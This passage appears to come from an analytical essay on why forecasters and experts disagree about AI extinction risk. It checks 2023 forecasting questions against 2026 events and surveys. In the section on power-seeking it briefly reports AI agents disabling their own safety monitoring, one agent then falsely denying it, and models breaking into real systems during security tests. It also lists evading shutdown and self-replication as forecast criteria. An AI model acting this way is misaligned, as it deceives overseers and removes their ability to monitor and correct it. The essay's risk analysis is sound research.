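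Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is less hopeful. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, a rough figure meant to emphasize how many fundamental debates remain unresolved. Irving wants to pause AI development now because people probably won't settle these debates until it is too late to change course.

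A skeptic could reasonably ask why unresolved debates should leave anyone at 50% instead of 1%. Irving's point about timing doesn't depend on the number, though, because someone at 1% could also expect the decisive evidence to come too late. Irving agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the evidence is far from conclusive, but disagrees with them about what governments should do in the meantime. That depends partly on how a person weighs liberty against precaution, so no forecasting question about 2030 will settle it.

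### Money and loyalty

People in each camp also suspect the other side of bad motives. Some critics say AI companies warn about extinction to make their products sound powerful, distract from present harms or win regulations that shut out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders who give these warnings gave them before they had AI companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10% or more.

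This is good evidence against profit as the main source of concern, particularly the warnings made before the companies existed. It bears less on group loyalty. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that a high estimate of the risk has become a sign of commitment in AI safety circles, but they offer no measurement of either effect. They also suspect that forecasters lean toward worry because their community overlaps with effective altruism. That fits the 2022 tournament poorly, since few of its superforecasters had attended effective altruism meetups.

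Skeptics can have interests too, since AI companies and their investors may gain from light regulation. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting attacks on people who warn about AI, but acknowledges that groups spreading the warnings are also well funded. A campaign in 2026 can't explain what superforecasters believed in 2023, though loyalty to their group might explain some of it. Superforecasters are a small community that values sober judgment, and a member who announced a 25% chance of extinction would stand out.

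Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these pressures affects people's estimates. Researchers could record people's forecasts before and after they join AI companies, safety organizations or forecasting groups. If newcomers' estimates drift toward their colleagues', the group is probably influencing them. If their estimates already matched when they joined, the groups are attracting people who agree. Neither result would show whose estimate was right, because biased people can still be correct.

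### Telling standards from facts

One result suggests that facts explain much of the gap. In a study by McCaslin and colleagues, superforecasters who supposed that four questions all had alarming answers raised their average estimate of the probability of extinction to about 10%. If standards of evidence were the whole explanation, supposing new facts should have made much less difference. Concerned experts didn't do the same exercise, so nobody knows how much of the gap would have remained.

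A better test would use subjects other than AI. Researchers could collect several hundred claims whose outcomes they know but participants don't, such as old predictions about obscure technologies or the results of little-known medical trials. Participants would give a probability for each claim, see one piece of evidence and answer again. The researchers would choose at random whether the evidence was a theoretical argument with several steps, a record of how often similar claims had been true, or a small demonstration.

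If theoretical arguments moved the concerned camp's odds much more than the skeptics', even on subjects unrelated to AI, the camps would have different standards of evidence. If both camps responded alike, their disagreement would more likely come from their priors or from their beliefs about AI in particular. Researchers could distinguish these two causes by showing both camps the same new findings about AI. If the findings multiplied everyone's odds by similar factors but left the camps far apart, the main difference would be their priors.

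Because the outcomes are known, researchers could also check which camp's way of weighing evidence produced better forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that success at forecasting medical trials and old technologies may not carry over to an unprecedented event. But a camp that did badly would have less reason to trust its judgment about AI.

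## Whether the disagreement has lasted since 2023

In 2023, two months of discussion barely changed the camps' views. AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters expected. If the camps disagreed mainly about how capable AI would become, this progress should have brought their forecasts of catastrophe closer together. In surveys from 2026, superforecasters and experts nearly agree on when very capable AI will arrive, but there is much less evidence that they agree on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

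### The 2023 questions in December 2026

Most of the 37 questions that Rosenberg and colleagues asked don't resolve until 2030, but events already bear on several of them. The table gives the key wording of seven.

| Subject | What has to happen by 2030 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Novel mathematics | An AI system is "responsible for the solution to at least one of" the Collatz conjecture, Hilbert's unsolved problems and the remaining Millennium Prize problems | Met, subject to a panel's ruling |
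| Coding | An AI can "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" | Unjudged |
| Replication and shutdown | METR, "or a project with similar objectives", concludes that leading models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", can "effectively acquire resources" and can "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'" | Unjudged |
| Power-seeking | There is "a significant concrete example of power-seeking behavior" in a large leading model, showing "actual capability for sustained deception of human experts" | Unjudged |
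| Shutdown after power-seeking | Developers try to "disable or destroy" an AI of their own that cost at least $10 million, after it shows one of seven listed behaviors | Unjudged |
| Required testing | The US government "implements regulation requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed" | Unmet |
| Forecasting | In 2030, an AI is "more accurate than the median forecast from a team of 10 superforecasters" on 100 set questions | Too early to judge |

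The mathematics question has the clearest answer. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. Both problems are on the Millennium Prize list, and the Riemann hypothesis is also on Hilbert's list.

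Under the fine print, researchers at Open Philanthropy must also judge that someone found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI. According to Alpöge's account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This appears to satisfy the wording, which doesn't require the AI to have worked alone.

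Neither camp had expected such a result to change its forecast of catastrophe much. The skeptics' median forecast was 0.12% if AI solved one of these problems and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned camp's medians were 20% if AI succeeded and 23.75% if it didn't. The medians for success match those with which the two camps ended the study, so by their own forecasts, this 2026 result should leave them about as far apart as before.

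The 17 million correct lines of Lean don't settle the coding question, even though a Lean proof is also code. Lean rejects any invalid step, so a model can see exactly where to try again. Most software has no such check, and a program can run smoothly while doing the wrong thing. The question also specifies "reliably" bug-free code. METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes in May. Later models are stronger, but an 80% success rate is a lower standard than the question sets. Either answer to the coding question would leave the median skeptic's estimate at 0.12%.

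The question about replication and shutdown matters more because it was the study's best convergent crux. To resolve it, an evaluator has to conclude that models have all three abilities, based on real-world conditions or close simulations, so an alarming incident isn't enough. Each evaluator decides what counts as "effective", and if evaluators disagree, a panel determines what most of them believe. METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report weakly suggests the answer is no, though it did not rule on the three abilities. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July, mainly because their capabilities were limited.

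Developers have reported behavior that comes closer to the power-seeking questions. In October 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. The false denial was deception, but the relevant question requires sustained deception of experts and doesn't specify who decides what qualifies.

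The related question about shutdowns has a more concrete list of behaviors, including hacking and getting around developers' attempts to restrict the system. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, so people could reasonably disagree about whether this was power-seeking. The question also requires developers to respond by trying to disable or destroy the system, so ending a test would not be enough.

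The US government had not adopted a testing requirement that met the wording. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI as of December 4, none of them law. On June 12, the government had suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) notes that this order came after the models' release, and it restricted who could use them rather than requiring tests. So far, events favor the skeptics, who doubted that a testing law would pass by 2030.

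AI has roughly caught up with skilled people at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two on its own benchmark and reported the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A contest on Metaculus had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

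Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity claim, objecting that people can answer some of the benchmark's questions about real-world events from existing records, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July ever. The 2023 question addresses this problem by requiring that half of its 100 questions have long data series behind them and that half do not, such as who will win a small town's mayoral race. An AI that was strong only on the first kind might still lose. If an AI did win, the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe would be 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

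### How far forecasters underestimated AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on 38 short-run questions from the 2022 tournament. For four tests of AI, it reports the probability each group had given to the result that AI actually achieved.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
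| Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The superforecasters were further off. Their median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, compared with 2030 for the experts.

These results favor the experts' view of AI progress. For each of the four tests, the experts' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. The tests overlap heavily, since a model that gets better at reasoning will improve on most of them, so the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, would therefore overstate the evidence. The results also concern AI's abilities rather than the danger.

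Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on some climate technologies. For example, they expected that by 2024 machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

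Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of long-run risk, and the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the least accurate. This suggests that comparing track records won't settle the dispute, but the test is weak. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, and they also covered energy, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. Accuracy in forecasting hydrogen prices may have little to do with judgment about AI. The correlation for AI questions alone would be more relevant, but also noisy because there were so few of them.

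Forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution within months.

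One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. A long run of misses in the same direction is harder to attribute to chance, and should make people who expected slow progress less confident about their dates. Whether skeptics should also worry more depends on why they were skeptical. Those who thought AI would be too weak to threaten anyone by 2100 have a good reason to reconsider. But skeptics who expected powerful AI and doubted that it would escape control, as the superforecasters rating Carlsmith's premises did, could admit they were wrong about the speed of progress and leave their forecast of catastrophe almost unchanged.

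### Dates for powerful AI have converged

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has repeatedly surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project.

In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040. They used a scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups shrank by about half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. Dropout can't explain this, because these averages include only people who answered both surveys.

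The groups also gave similar dates for artificial general intelligence. The survey defined this as a commercial AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks of every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Superforecasters also expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks, at METR's 80% success rate, by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

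These are forecasts of when panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it arrives. The institute previously revised its account of an early result after readers pointed out that it had treated forecasts of panelists' future opinions as forecasts of AI progress.

People who already expected fast progress have changed their forecasts less. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports only slightly earlier dates from the team behind the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will automate programming and then AI research. Much of the convergence therefore seems to come from people who expected slower progress moving their dates earlier.

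*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, found the same shift toward earlier dates in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. It adds that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. This observation fits the 2023 study well, although it does not come from an experiment that held people's information constant.

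The camps in that study already agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, so agreeing on dates would have done little to bring them closer. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to displace humans as the main force in the world, which the panel's questions about AGI don't cover.

### Forecasts of catastrophe in 2026

The panel's ninth wave, conducted in May and June 2026, came closer to the question of catastrophe. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical work in the rapid one.

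| Median expert forecast of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These experts think the speed of progress affects the risk but doesn't determine the outcome. Even if AI surpasses the best humans by 2030, the median expert sees a 90% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe this century. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity died, which is close to Carlsmith and Soares's dispute about warning shots.

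Agreement on timelines might not close the gap between the 2023 camps. As a rough calculation, suppose a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12% comes to expect rapid rather than slow progress, and raises that estimate fivefold, as the median expert's forecasts for 2100 would imply. The new estimate would be 0.6%, still far below the concerned camp's 20%. The fivefold figure is uncertain, because the panel's question covers less severe disasters than the 2023 study did and a skeptic might react more strongly than an expert, but it would have to be much larger to bring the camps together.

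In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100, without assuming any particular speed of progress. The panel's medians are lower in both scenarios, but the two groups are too different for this to show that experts have become less worried. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, while the tournament's experts had unusually close ties to effective altruism.

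The institute's published summary of the wave gives only the experts' medians for AI catastrophe and no group's forecast of extinction, so it can't show whether superforecasters have moved from the 0.38% they gave for AI extinction in 2022. This matters because the skeptics' most informative question in the 2023 study was whether the tournament's superforecasters would put the risk at 5% or more when surveyed again in 2030.

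The summary does compare the groups on a much smaller disaster than extinction, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters evidently think AI could do serious harm, so their low forecasts of extinction in earlier studies probably came from doubt that the harm would go that far.

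### Public exchanges in 2025 and 2026

Sarma and colleagues divide the dispute over AGI into three cruxes: whether current methods can produce it, how quickly its abilities would then grow, and how quickly society would change as a result. Prominent people on opposing sides now disagree less about some of these cruxes, but they still disagree about catastrophe.

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and others behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years, published a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread gradually, as electricity did. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much more general systems arrived, that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon, and that nobody had solved alignment. These agreements shifted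 much of their argument from what very powerful AI would be like to whether it was coming soon.

On November 27, 2026, Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in an episode called *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gave a chance of more than 50% to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself until it is better than any human expert, before 2029. Erdil gave it about 20%, and put the median date for full automation at 2040. These numbers are close compared with those in the 2023 study, where the camps' medians differed by a factor of 167. But the debate's numbers are about timing, and two people could agree on the date of an intelligence explosion and still disagree completely about whether humanity would survive it.

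Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan set out their current position earlier that month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They think human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against its risks. A reader who expects an intelligence explosion could agree that capabilities will keep improving quickly and still object that slow institutions won't protect people from a system that can act without their cooperation. The crux is then how much power AI can gain before institutions adopt it, which a new benchmark score won't settle.

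Patel's own change of mind shows that events can change a person's forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. The 2023 participants had expected this kind of evidence to leave their forecasts nearly unchanged, but they were forecasting catastrophe, while Patel changed his timeline, so both reactions could be reasonable.

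### Did the 2023 participants update as they predicted?

To learn whether the 22 participants in the 2023 study changed their views as they had said they would, researchers would have to go back to them with the conditional forecasts they gave at the time. The institute's accuracy check can't settle this because it scored forecasts from 2022, and its expert panel can't because it is a separate group.

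The mathematics question would be a good place to start a follow-up. Most participants predicted little or no change in their views, so asking them again would test whether people underestimate how much an event will affect them. If the median skeptic's estimate had risen from 0.12% to 2%, the study's low score for the question would have been badly misleading. But researchers would have to separate the effect of the proofs from that of three years of other news, and asking people why they changed their minds is an unreliable way to do that.

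Participants could update their forecasts on the open questions every few months, and again within days of a testing law passing or METR publishing a finding. Asking when they expect powerful AI separately from how likely they think catastrophe is would show which estimate had changed.
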